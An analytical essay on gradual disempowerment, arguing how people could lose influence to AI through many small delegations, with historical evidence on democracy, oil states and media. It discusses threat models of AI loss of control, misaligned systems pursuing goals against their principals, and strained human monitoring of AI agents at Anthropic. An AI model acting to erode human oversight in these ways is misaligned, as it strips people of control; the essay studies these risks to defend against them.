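# Democratic institutions, social norms and human-in-the-loop rules as defences against losing human influence to AI

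## How people could lose influence to AI without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment is the cumulative loss of human influence as people hand work and decisions to AI systems in many separate steps. It involves no AI rebellion or seizure of power, and each step may look sensible on its own. When the idea emerged, most writing about AI catastrophe concerned a sudden takeover, but gradual disempowerment calls for different defences. Three candidates are democratic institutions, social norms that favour human decisions, and human-in-the-loop laws, under which a decision takes effect only after a person has acted on it.

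Imagine a county office that decides disability benefit claims. It buys an AI system that reads each file and recommends granting or refusing the claim, and a caseworker then decides. The recommendations are mostly good. After a year the caseworkers follow nearly all of them, so the managers allow less time for each file. A year later the office lets the system settle every claim it rates as clear, and it stops replacing caseworkers who retire. The law still gives the decision to the office's director, and her signature is on every letter.

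The director still has her formal authority, the legal right to decide. But human influence, the extent to which what people want changes what the office does, has shrunk. A caseworker who thought a rule harsh used to be able to interpret it generously, and a claimant could explain to her why the medical form missed his bad weeks. Human agency is a person's or group's capacity to form their own aims and act on them effectively. The claimant may well have more agency now, even though he has less say over the office, because his money arrives in two days instead of three months and he can plan around it.

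*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is close to agency in this sense. On this account, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, since disruption alone can be enough. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is in question and at what level. The director may have more control than before, because the software applies her instructions uniformly, while the claimants have less, and the legislature that could repeal the scheme may have lost none.

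Letting an AI system make, or in practice settle, a decision that a person used to make (delegation) therefore does not prove disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people may delegate a great deal and still keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The county would be in a much worse position once its last experienced caseworker left and nobody could run the office by hand.

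### The argument in six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the same thing could happen to whole societies. They apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines, and call an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it gives humans what they want. Their argument has six claims.

1. Governments, economies and other large systems respond to human action and, broadly, produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
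2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also rely on human labour and thought in order to run.
3. If that reliance declines, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people did.
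5. The systems depend on one another, so a drift in one can worsen the drift in others. A rich industry can buy favourable policy, for example, and grow richer from it.
6. If enough of them drift, especially together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. With enough of this even survival could be in doubt, and the authors count such an outcome as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

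None of this requires an AI system with hostile aims. Each system may do what its owner asked, which is why the authors think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would be insufficient. Competition pushes firms to rely less on people. A firm that insists on close human oversight risks losing to a rival that gives it up, and a firm can copy software for the cost of computing power, while a skilled worker takes years to train. People may also expect an occupation to disappear before a machine can do the job. Fewer of them then train for it and employers stop paying for the training, which makes replacement more likely and eventually necessary.

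### Explicit control and leverage

Much of the argument depends on institutions' reliance on people. Explicit control is influence that people use on purpose, such as by voting, suing, striking or boycotting. Leverage is influence they have because an institution needs their work, taxes, military service or compliance, and it is what Kulveit and colleagues mean by "implicit" alignment. It can operate without anyone intending it. A government that needs a productive workforce has a reason to build schools whether or not parents lobby for them, and one that recruits its police from the population has to consider that officers may refuse an order against their neighbours.

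People have economic leverage through a loop in which firms pay them for work, they spend what they earn, and firms produce what they want to buy. Kulveit and colleagues cite American figures showing that consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and that labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, the wages for that work would stop. Without redistribution on a new scale, people would also lose much of the spending through which they now influence what firms produce.

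Culture also depends on people to adopt customs and ideologies and pass them on. Those that badly harmed their followers have tended to disappear along with the communities that held them. This constraint would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and increasingly consumed cultural material themselves. The change might begin well before then, with people who rely on chatbots at work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a stage in which human workers compete with human-AI teams, which could win on efficiency even if their output reflected human values less well.

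Explicit control and leverage are hard to separate. A strike is deliberate, but it works because the employer needs the strikers. A boycott needs customers with money to withhold. Even an election result takes effect only because officials, police and taxpayers comply with it. A good deal of explicit control may be leverage used deliberately. This matters for all three defences because people would have to maintain each of them deliberately. If explicit control can work without leverage, citizens could vote to keep their influence long after the economy had stopped needing them. Otherwise, their laws and norms would lose force just when they had few other sources of influence.

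No known modern society could do without its people, so the claim is difficult to test directly. The closest comparison Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, which gets most of its money from sources such as oil and little from taxing its citizens' earnings. How well the comparison holds depends on the historical evidence.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets, the state and public opinion can influence each other in ways that don't serve people, so the state won't necessarily restrain markets, and public opinion won't necessarily restrain the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both law and attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also create one in another. Suppose a state taxes the profits of AI firms and pays every citizen an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends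 on their taxes, so leverage shifts from them to the government.

A more basic objection is that the story leaves out resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted. It describes one account in which society hands its decisions to AI systems without people ever challenging them. The criticism has some force, because the six claims are mostly about incentives, and people have sometimes acted against incentives when they could see where these led. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they answer that firms which profit from replacing workers will spend some of the profit on swaying policy and opinion. That is believable, but how strong the effect would be is an empirical question, and their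 argument includes no estimate of it.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence to AI without becoming poorer. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth through shares, redistribution or a basic income, while their part in economic decisions shrinks. A state in this condition might have less crime, less petty corruption and better services. It would still hold elections on schedule, but the winning politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law was. As a cultural example, Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant and widely distributed than ever, even though their cultures have become marginal within the states where they live.

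Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even though measured economic output was very high. Citizens might be unable to follow the rules they lived under without an AI system to interpret them, and security forces might no longer need human recruits to enforce those rules.

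The relative kind is hard to notice because the usual indicators improve. The invented benefits office, for example, has shorter queues and probably fewer complaints. The step from there to the absolute kind is the more speculative part of the argument. A comfortable population with little influence might stay comfortable for a long time, but it would have no means of insisting on it. Sienicki and Sienicki, who treat permanent disempowerment as one of several possible endpoints, ask for separate evidence at each step, including evidence that people had lost every realistic way back. The case for defending human influence does not depend on that last step. Kulveit and colleagues already regard the relative kind as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources to goals it had chosen.

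### Where the three defences fit

Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible remedies into four groups:

- measuring the problem, for example by tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make, or how complex legislation has become;
- preventing excessive AI influence, through mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI-generated revenue, and cultural norms that support human agency;
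- strengthening human influence, with faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, and better forecasting tools;
- system-wide alignment, which is so far a research programme on how a civilisation of people and AI systems could keep serving people.

Human-in-the-loop laws and norms that favour human decisions are meant to limit AI influence, while democratic institutions are meant to strengthen human influence. The authors expect the limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people give up by keeping a limit, the stronger their incentive to get round it. They also suggest that a more direct democracy might not satisfy citizens better in the long run, since it would leave the state more exposed to AI's effects on culture. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

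Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has begun to measure how much of its own work AI does. Its *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic reported there that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

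These are company self-reports, and people at Anthropic still decide which problems are worth working on and which results to trust. But their supervision has to cover a lot of AI work. Raj says about 30,000 AI agents are working on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time. The monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human.

On the related question of speed, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its models around twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily verify the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these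 redactions and reports that researchers on both sides remain quite uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

An AI developer's experience is a poor guide to what would happen in a county benefits office. Its staff build the tools they use, and they can test code by running it, but nobody can test a judgement about a claimant's back pain that way. The percentages also measure how much work was delegated, not how much influence anyone lost by delegating it. If the company's figures are right, though, an organisation can go from delegating almost none of its research work to delegating a quarter of it in six months.

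### What slowing the loss would mean

Slowing a process made of many handovers means delegating later, delegating less or making delegation easier to reverse. The county could wait until independent tests had compared the system with its caseworkers on difficult files. It could let the system grant claims but leave every refusal to a person. Or it could delegate freely but keep enough trained caseworkers, and enough control of its records, to take the work back.

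An office can delay delegating decisions to AI, or delegate only a few, and still find the change hard to reverse. A two-year delay does little good if the office lets its staff go in the meantime, and even a single delegated task can be very hard to take back if nobody remembers how to do it. Reversibility probably deserves the most weight, because an office that can still decide claims by hand can recover from delegating too early or too much. It is also the easiest safeguard to lose when budgets are tight, because it means paying people to maintain a skill the office hardly ever uses.

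## Does democracy depend on the state needing its citizens?

A benefits office can keep a few trained caseworkers in reserve, but an electorate has no similar backup. If citizens one day want their government to take back what it has handed to AI systems, they will have to use votes, lawsuits and protests, and these may not move a government that can manage without its citizens.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks that governments would probably stop listening to citizens they no longer needed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." The argument has three premises.

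1. States widened political rights, and kept them, largely because they needed people's labour, taxes and military service.
2. Advanced AI could meet those needs without most people.
3. Once the need has gone, elections, courts and constitutions will not preserve the rights by themselves.

If all three hold, a democracy could lose its substance while its constitution stayed in force.

A state's need for its citizens can push it towards democracy in several ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. One is bargaining over taxes. A ruler who wants money from people who can hide it or move it abroad has to offer them something in return, and an assembly that can refuse next year's taxes makes the offer believable. Another is fear of revolt, since a government that cannot control an angry crowd may prefer to share power with it. Duvenaud stresses a third, competition between states.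 In his account, freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth, so governments had a selfish reason to allow them.

Duvenaud cites North Korea as an example of how little control a population can have over its state. But the North Korean government depends on its people for farming, mining and a huge conscript army, and it has given them nothing like a free vote. A state that badly needs its people can still take what it needs from them by force. Premise 1 is more plausible if narrowed to the claim that free people have been more useful to states than unfree ones.

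Premise 2 is a forecast, and we cannot settle it by looking at history. Economists tend to object that even if machines do everything better, people will still be least bad at something, and somebody will pay them some wage to do it. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but answers that employing people has its own costs, so a business may not want them at any wage. He compares this to the fact that nobody hires twelve-year-olds for serious work at a dollar an hour, though doing so is also illegal. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a machine might eventually do a job for less than the cost of feeding a person, and that an office running at machine speed would have to wait for its human staff. Wiblin also granted that mass unemployment could take quite a while to arrive. The state may well stop needing citizens for different roles at different times, and it already needs fewer soldiers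 than it once did.

### What mass armies won for the people in them

Before the railway, an army could carry little food and had to live off the surrounding farmland, which limited its size. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains removed this limit, and the telegraph let generals command the larger armies. A state could now put a tenth of its population under arms, but it had to recruit that many soldiers from a broad section of society.

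Onorato and colleagues tested this on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Their first regressions compared each country with itself over time and looked for changes at three dates: 1789, when the French Revolution began and brought with it the idea of a nation in arms; 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war; and 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became practical. Army size and the share of the population in uniform both rose from 1859 and fell from 1970, but neither changed detectably in 1789. The researchers then added the length of each country's railway network and whether it owned cruise missiles. Longer networks went with larger armies and missiles with smaller ones, and the dates no longer had a statistically significant effect. The railway result is firmer because there is evidence that governments seldom laid extra track in expectation of war, whereas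 the researchers have no similar assurance about missiles.

So technology first raised the need for soldiers and then lowered it. Army sizes cannot show whether that need won anyone political rights. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that elites began to provide public goods, and to take less for themselves, so that the population would accept conscription and endure war. They date the change to the late eighteenth century, earlier than the railway evidence would suggest. They also argue that elites used nation-building to make the population more uniform. Public goods and nation-building are not voting rights, though, and a government that wants loyal soldiers may not want to let them vote.

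The decades since 1970 provide a rough test of premise 3. The great powers came to need far fewer soldiers, yet the democracies among them did not take the vote away from the men they had stopped conscripting, and many dictatorships elsewhere became democracies. This is only limited reassurance, because these states still needed workers and taxpayers. Onorato and colleagues also point to research linking the mass wars of the twentieth century to a sharp fall in the income share of the rich and to more progressive taxes. Gains like these may be easier to lose than the vote, since a government can reverse them in an ordinary budget.

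### Threshing machines, riots and the Reform Act

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain the spread of the vote by the threat of revolution. When the rich face an angry crowd, they can promise better poor relief, but everyone knows they may break the promise once the crowd has gone home. Extending the vote is more believable because it changes who decides on taxes and relief in later years.

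In this theory, the state needs its citizens' obedience. That supports premise 1, but the theory fits premise 3 badly, because people accept the vote in place of a revolution only if they expect it to keep its force after the threat has faded. Acemoglu and Robinson do not treat democracy as permanent, however. In their later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the rich may overthrow it if it costs them too much.

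One episode in English history connects a labour-saving machine with the extension of the vote. Farm labourers used to spend much of the winter threshing grain by hand, and the threshing machine took away this work when they had little else to do. In the summer of 1830, labourers in Kent began smashing the machines. The unrest spread over much of rural England, with around 3,000 incidents of machine-breaking, arson and intimidation. Threatening letters were signed "Captain Swing", the name of a fictitious leader.

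In *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used farm advertisements in newspapers from 66 English and Welsh towns to locate threshing machines. Riots were much more likely in parishes with advertisements for the machines. This does not prove that the machines caused the riots, since farmers might have bought them where labourers were already causing trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil, because the machines were useful mainly for wheat. Land suited to wheat had both more machines and more riots. This second test assumes that wheat districts had no other feature that made riots more likely, which is debatable because they had their own pattern of seasonal unemployment.

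The riots fell between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was in effect a vote on reforming Parliament. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) found that, across 244 English constituencies, reformers won a larger share of the seats in 1831 where there had been more riots within ten kilometres. Only about 340,000 men could vote, and Aidt and Franck conclude that seeing the violence at first hand led some of them to back reform. Some may have felt sympathy more than fear, and there is no way to tell the two apart from election results. The new House of Commons passed a reform bill, the Lords eventually gave way, and the Great Reform Act became law in June 1832.

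The labourers themselves gained very little. The authorities hanged nineteen of them and shipped nearly 500 to Australia. The Act gave the vote mostly to middle-class householders, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884. The labourers had leverage because they were dangerous to people who already had votes, in a countryside with hardly any police, and not because they were needed. They were rioting because farmers had begun to do without them.

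This is a mixed precedent for people who lose their work to AI. Unemployed people can still have influence if they can cause disruption and someone with power responds to it. But a government with automated surveillance and policing would have less to fear from them than the landowners of 1830 had from their labourers. AI could also help people organise. Duvenaud says the biggest reason for hope is AI advisers that really serve their users, but he doubts that governments will let citizens have systems that are good at organising against the government. He expects officials to keep the fully obedient versions and everyone else to get "hobbled" ones.

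### Rights that the state's needs do not explain

New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, after nearly 32,000 women signed a petition for it. The colony had always depended on women's work, so its need for them cannot explain why they gained the vote when they did. A long campaign and a change in what people thought fair explain the timing better. In 2002, Canada's Supreme Court ruled that the government could not deny the vote to prisoners serving sentences of two years or more, who have less bargaining power than almost any other group.

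Retired people are the largest such group. Most no longer work, armies don't recruit them, and many receive more from the state than they pay in. Yet they keep the vote, and politicians in many countries are nervous about cutting their pensions.

Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what others need from them. Foreigners make up most of the population of Qatar and of the United Arab Emirates and do most of the private-sector work, but they have almost no political rights. The economy needs migrant workers as a group, but employers can replace any one of them, and a worker who makes trouble risks deportation.

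These cases count against a strict version of premise 1, but they do less to weaken the argument as a whole. Retired people have working children, and every worker expects to retire, so a government that abandoned pensioners would anger people it does need. The Canadian prisoners benefited from a charter of rights and a court that people the state needed had built and still supported. Advanced AI could put nearly everyone in the pensioners' position at once, with no large working population left to take their side, a situation no democracy has been through.

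Duvenaud expects that people without work would become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government to pay their group more would be the only way left to get ahead. He argues that politics would become unstable and governments would look for ways to shut citizens out. But his prediction partly supports the opposing view, because if campaigning still wins people money, explicit control has survived the loss of their leverage as workers, at least for a while.

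### Oil states as a test

Rentier states such as the big oil producers offer a rough check on premise 3. Many studies have found that oil wealth helps dictatorships survive, an effect political scientists call the resource curse. Haber and Menaldo disputed this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011).

Most of the earlier studies compared oil states with other states over a few recent decades. That can mislead if something older, such as a country's history or geography, explains both its politics and its reliance on oil. In a draft of the same paper, Haber and Menaldo (2008) complained that the usual method treats Venezuela as though it would have developed like Denmark if it had never found oil. They thought Colombia was a fairer comparison, because the two had been one country until 1830 and both were poor and authoritarian when Venezuela discovered oil in 1917.

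Haber and Menaldo's published study used data from 1800 to 2006 to follow 163 countries over time. Growing reliance on natural resources was not associated with more authoritarian government, and in many versions of the analysis it was associated with more democracy, a "resource blessing".

Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis on the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that the answer depended on the period. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of international companies took most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. Then governments nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies into better contracts. By one estimate Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Few rulers had a large oil income of their own before these changes, but many did afterwards.

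The curse appears at about the same time. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 worth of oil per person, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500 worth. Andersen and Ross also criticised the earlier study's country-by-country analysis, which found a pattern consistent with a curse in only eight of 53 resource-reliant countries. Most oil states had become somewhat more democratic, but the analysis didn't compare them with countries without oil, which had become much more democratic in the same years.

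Their evidence points to a real but fairly modest effect. When they assumed that oil's influence changed in 1980, an increase of about $2,600 in oil income per person was associated with a fall of one point over five years on a 100-point scale of democracy. When they assumed it changed in 1984, the fall was 4.7 points. They believe these figures understate oil's effect on dictatorships, because the models average over all countries and oil seems to have little effect in democracies.

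Lall, in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, supports their dating by a different method. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies, so discarding every incomplete record removes many dictatorships from the data. Haber and Menaldo's main analysis lost 67% of its eligible observations this way, including those from every major oil producer that had never democratised. When Lall estimated the missing values from the available data, the blessing disappeared but the curse after 1980 remained.

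The timing suggests that having oil mattered less than who received the money. Oil did little visible harm to democracy while foreign companies took most of the profit. The harm appeared when governments gained an income that did not depend on their citizens. AI might follow either pattern. A government that owned the AI systems would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. One that lived by taxing a few AI companies would depend on those companies, which would give them leverage over it.

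### Why Norway stayed democratic

Most of this evidence concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies, but Premise 3 is about existing democracies. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) examined the effect of resource dependence separately in democracies and autocracies. They classed 166 countries as one or the other in each year between 1816 and 2006, then estimated how a country's dependence on resources in one year affected its chance of being a democracy in the next.

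If an autocracy about as dependent on resources as Egypt doubled that dependence, its chance of being a democracy a year later fell by 24%, for example from 5% to 3.8%. Lasting increases had a larger effect. If the same country's dependence rose by a quarter and stayed there, its chance of being a democracy ten years later fell by nearly a third. The estimated effects on existing democracies were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

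Norway is the usual example. Like Canada, Britain and the United States, it had established democratic institutions before it discovered its large oil reserves. Wiens and colleagues argue that citizens of these countries could therefore watch how the government used the money and stop it from dismantling those institutions. If they are right, premise 3 is too strong, because established institutions can survive a large income that comes mostly from sources other than taxpayers.

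But Norway is a weaker test than its oil wealth suggests. Wiens and colleagues put it in their low-dependence group, where resource income averaged between 3% and 8% of GDP. Their high-dependence group started at 25%, and every country in it was an autocracy. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a democracy that lived mainly on such income would fare. Norwegians also still work, pay high taxes and do military service, so their government still needs them in all the ways that premise 1 lists.

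Lall's results for democracies are less reassuring. When he filled the gaps in another dataset, he found that revenue from state-owned enterprises, much of it from oil, made democracies less stable, though again only after about 1980. In a third dataset, which Ross had compiled, oil income raised the risk that a democracy would turn authoritarian. The estimated effect was about the same size in richer and poorer countries, but it was statistically significant only in those with an income below $5,000 per person. The estimate for richer countries was far less precise, probably because rich democracies fail so rarely, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that they are safe.

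Ross argues that oil money strengthens whoever holds office. An elected leader can keep citizens content with low taxes and generous spending while dismantling the limits on his own power. A government that paid everyone an income out of AI profits could do the same.

The comparison with oil states understates the risk in one way, because an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and carry its guns, and AI might take over these jobs too. It also overstates the risk in another way, because most of the states used as evidence for the resource curse were already autocracies when the money arrived, whereas several of the countries most advanced in AI are old, rich democracies. The evidence gives fairly good reason to think that institutions protect people better if they exist before the state becomes independent of its citizens, but much less reason to think that they would keep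 protecting people if that independence became complete.

### Would anyone keep power?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has also written about AI-enabled coups, thinks the argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he agrees that a state with no use for its citizens' labour would have less reason to serve them. But he argues that power would then pass to a relatively small number of capital owners, executives and officials, who would lose it too only if the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that the systems pursued goals that conflicted with the wishes of the people they were meant to serve. He can imagine everyone losing power to well-aligned AI, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

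His economic argument is that wages may disappear, but some people will still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them heavily and distribute the proceeds. Kulveit replied beneath the post that property and taxes both need a state to enforce them, so everything would depend more on the state. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but workers who lose their savings today can still earn wages, which people living entirely on dividends or state payments could not do.

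They disagree most about the people at the top. Davidson cannot see why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would compete until none of them had any power left. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, they would be few enough to strike a deal, and they would meet repeatedly, which makes a deal easier to keep. He tried to construct the best case against his view, in which about twenty leading companies and several rival blocs sell people AI systems that flatter them, and leaders come to treat warnings as attacks. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

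Kulveit thinks this misunderstands large organisations. In his view, the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation more than they control it, and he expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than whoever holds office. His example is the British monarchy, where officials do many things in the king's name that he has no real say in. The tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs duties since about the thirteenth century. Unlike the present king, early kings had a lot of say over these duties and could spend the money.

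He also argues that if a government's AI systems serve the state in general, the people at the top will end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems instead serve one president, the republic has become a personal dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would fight. Davidson responds by asking why AI systems would favour the state over the people who run it, and why those people would not notice and change the systems' goals.

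Another participant in the discussion objected that kings lost their power through force rather than gradual drift. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed, James II defied it and was deposed, and Louis XVI was executed in France. On this account, Parliament could get the crown's remaining powers by asking only after these events. The equivalent would be AI systems taking some countries by force and others then surrendering, which is much closer to the familiar takeover scenario than to gradual disempowerment.

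Violence decided the open fights, but the monarchy lost much of its power later and more quietly. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708. In 1832, with the country close to revolt, William IV reluctantly agreed to create enough new peers to get the Reform Act through the Lords. But in each case power passed to Parliament, an organised body of people who wanted it and could cut off the monarch's money. Kulveit's version needs something to fill the role Parliament played. A government's routines might do so if the people in office could no longer check what its AI systems proposed, but the history of the monarchy does not show that this would happen.

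This dispute matters less to most citizens than it might seem. Davidson finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while owners and leaders keep theirs, which is bad enough for anyone who relies on a vote. The dispute matters more for deciding when to act. Davidson would leave much of the work until later, because a gradual loss gives people time to understand it and respond. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expects the gradual stage to end suddenly. People's ties to the state would weaken and much of the military would be automated, and then a coup or some new kind of cartel would take what was left. If he is right, people would have to strengthen their institutions while the state still needs its citizens.

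## What newspapers, broadcasting, the internet and electronic voting did to participation

People have to take part in politics to strengthen their institutions while the state still needs its citizens, and new technology has several times changed how many do so. Political participation is anything ordinary people do to influence a government, such as voting, joining a party, signing a petition or marching through the capital. Researchers mostly study turnout, the share of eligible people who vote, because official records of it go back a long way.

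A technology can change participation by altering what people know about politics, how they spend their time, how easily they organise, or whose vote the authorities count. It can have several of these effects at once, and some may raise participation while others lower it. For example, television might show a family a president's speech and then a comedy that keeps them from reading the local paper.

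Dates alone can't show which effect was larger. American turnout fell in the decades after television arrived, but Vietnam and Watergate also happened in those decades. The better studies therefore use natural experiments, in which an accident of timing, geography or supply brought a technology to some places earlier than to similar ones.

### Newspapers, radio and informed voters

In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2011) found that one additional newspaper raised turnout in US presidential and congressional elections by about 0.3 percentage points, or 30 more voters for every 10,000 people eligible. They used records of American dailies from 1869 to 2004 and concentrated on the years before 1929. A growing town is likely to attract a newspaper, and its turnout may be rising anyway, so they isolated the newspaper's effect by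 looking for changes in turnout at the time one opened or closed.

Most of the effect on turnout came from the first newspaper in a market, and a second or third added much less. Gentzkow and colleagues also found no evidence that partisan newspapers changed the parties' shares of the vote, with estimates precise enough to rule out even moderate effects. This is surprising, since many American papers of the period openly supported a party.

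Higher turnout doesn't by itself mean that a government does more of what people want. *Meet the Press* (Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio, 2014) comes closer to measuring whether it does. The paper followed medium-sized and large Italian cities from 1993 to 2010 and found that a new local newspaper raised turnout in municipal elections, made the city government more efficient and made sitting mayors more likely to be re-elected. Voters may have been rewarding better government, though mayors might also have benefited simply from appearing in the paper more often.

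Radio offers a more direct test because we can see where the money went. A politician who sends relief money to a county gains votes only if people there learn who sent it, and he can safely cut the money if nobody will know whom to blame. He therefore has a reason to favour places where people follow the news. Strömberg (2004), in *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, tested this reasoning on a large American relief programme of the 1930s, when radio was spreading quickly but unevenly. Counties with many radio listeners received more money. Poor counties with high unemployment also received more, but the effect of radio remained large after Strömberg accounted for these and other differences.

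Counties with many radios may have had other advantages that are harder to measure, such as better-organised local politicians. The result also concerns how the government divided relief money among counties, so some of the listeners' gains may have come at the expense of equally poor people without a radio. A new medium can shift influence between groups of citizens without increasing the influence of citizens as a whole.

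### Why television lowered turnout

Voter turnout in the United States fell as television spread, even though Americans were becoming richer and better educated and many legal barriers to registration were disappearing. If information brings people to the polls, television should have raised turnout.

Television reached American cities at different times, partly because regulators stopped licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952. Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used these differences to estimate its effect on turnout. He concluded that television caused at least a quarter, and perhaps as much as half, of the fall in turnout since the 1950s. The direction of the effect is more certain than its share of the decline, because estimating the share requires assuming that the effect seen when stations first opened also held in the decades that followed.

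Gentzkow's explanation is that people switched to television from media that covered politics more. When television entered a market, newspaper reading and radio listening dropped sharply, and people answered fewer of the political questions in election surveys correctly.

The newspaper study fits this account. Newspapers' effect on presidential turnout shrank after radio and television arrived, while their effect on congressional turnout stayed about the same until recent years. Broadcasters could replace newspapers as a source of news about the presidency, but they presumably offered little about individual congressional races.

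Television doesn't always discourage voting, though. Between 1994 and 2002 a number of American cities got their first local news programme in Spanish, which seems to have increased civic engagement among Hispanic residents. Newspapers can become less useful to voters without closing. In a doctoral dissertation, Ewing (2025) found that American papers bought by investment firms printed less about local politics and more about national politics and sport. Residents then knew less about local politics, and fewer of them voted in local elections.

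### Broadband in Italy, before and after 2008

The internet made it easier to avoid politics and also easier to organise. In Italy, researchers could observe both effects in turn.

*Politics 2.0* (Campante, Durante and Sobbrio, 2018) estimates how broadband affected political participation in Italian municipalities between 1996 and 2013. Early broadband ran over telephone lines, so the cost of supplying it to a town depended on the town's position in a network built for voice calls. The paper bases its estimate on that position because it was unrelated to how people would later feel about politics.

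Until 2008, broadband substantially reduced turnout in parliamentary elections. In an earlier version of their study, Campante and colleagues found that the decline came from voters with ideologically extreme views, who are not usually the least interested in politics. Broadband also encouraged other forms of participation, both online and offline. These findings make it less likely that turnout fell because people were watching videos instead of following the news, as happened with television. Many of those who stopped voting had probably given up on the parties on offer but were still interested in politics.

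After 2008 the effect on turnout essentially reversed. Local protest groups that had organised online came together as the Five-Star Movement, a party founded in 2009 by the comedian Beppe Grillo and the internet entrepreneur Gianroberto Casaleggio. It won about a quarter of the vote in its first parliamentary election, in 2013. Campante and colleagues describe this as turning "exit" back into "voice", the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for leaving an organisation and complaining to it.

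Someone who had studied only the elections up to 2008 would have concluded that broadband was bad for democracy, but might have concluded the opposite from elections starting in 2013. The recovery in turnout depended on political entrepreneurs who saw votes to win, and on electoral rules that let a new party compete for them. These data can't show whether the returning voters got the policies they wanted.

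### Mobile internet and trust in government

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combines maps of fast mobile internet (3G) coverage with surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. On average, people's approval of their government fell as coverage grew.

Phone companies choose where to build first, so 3G does not arrive at random, and a region that gets it early may be changing in other ways. But approval of the government fell only where it did not censor the internet, and fell further where it censored newspapers and television. A general change such as rising incomes or faster city growth would be unlikely to produce that pattern. It makes much more sense if people were using their phones to find out what the traditional media had kept from them.

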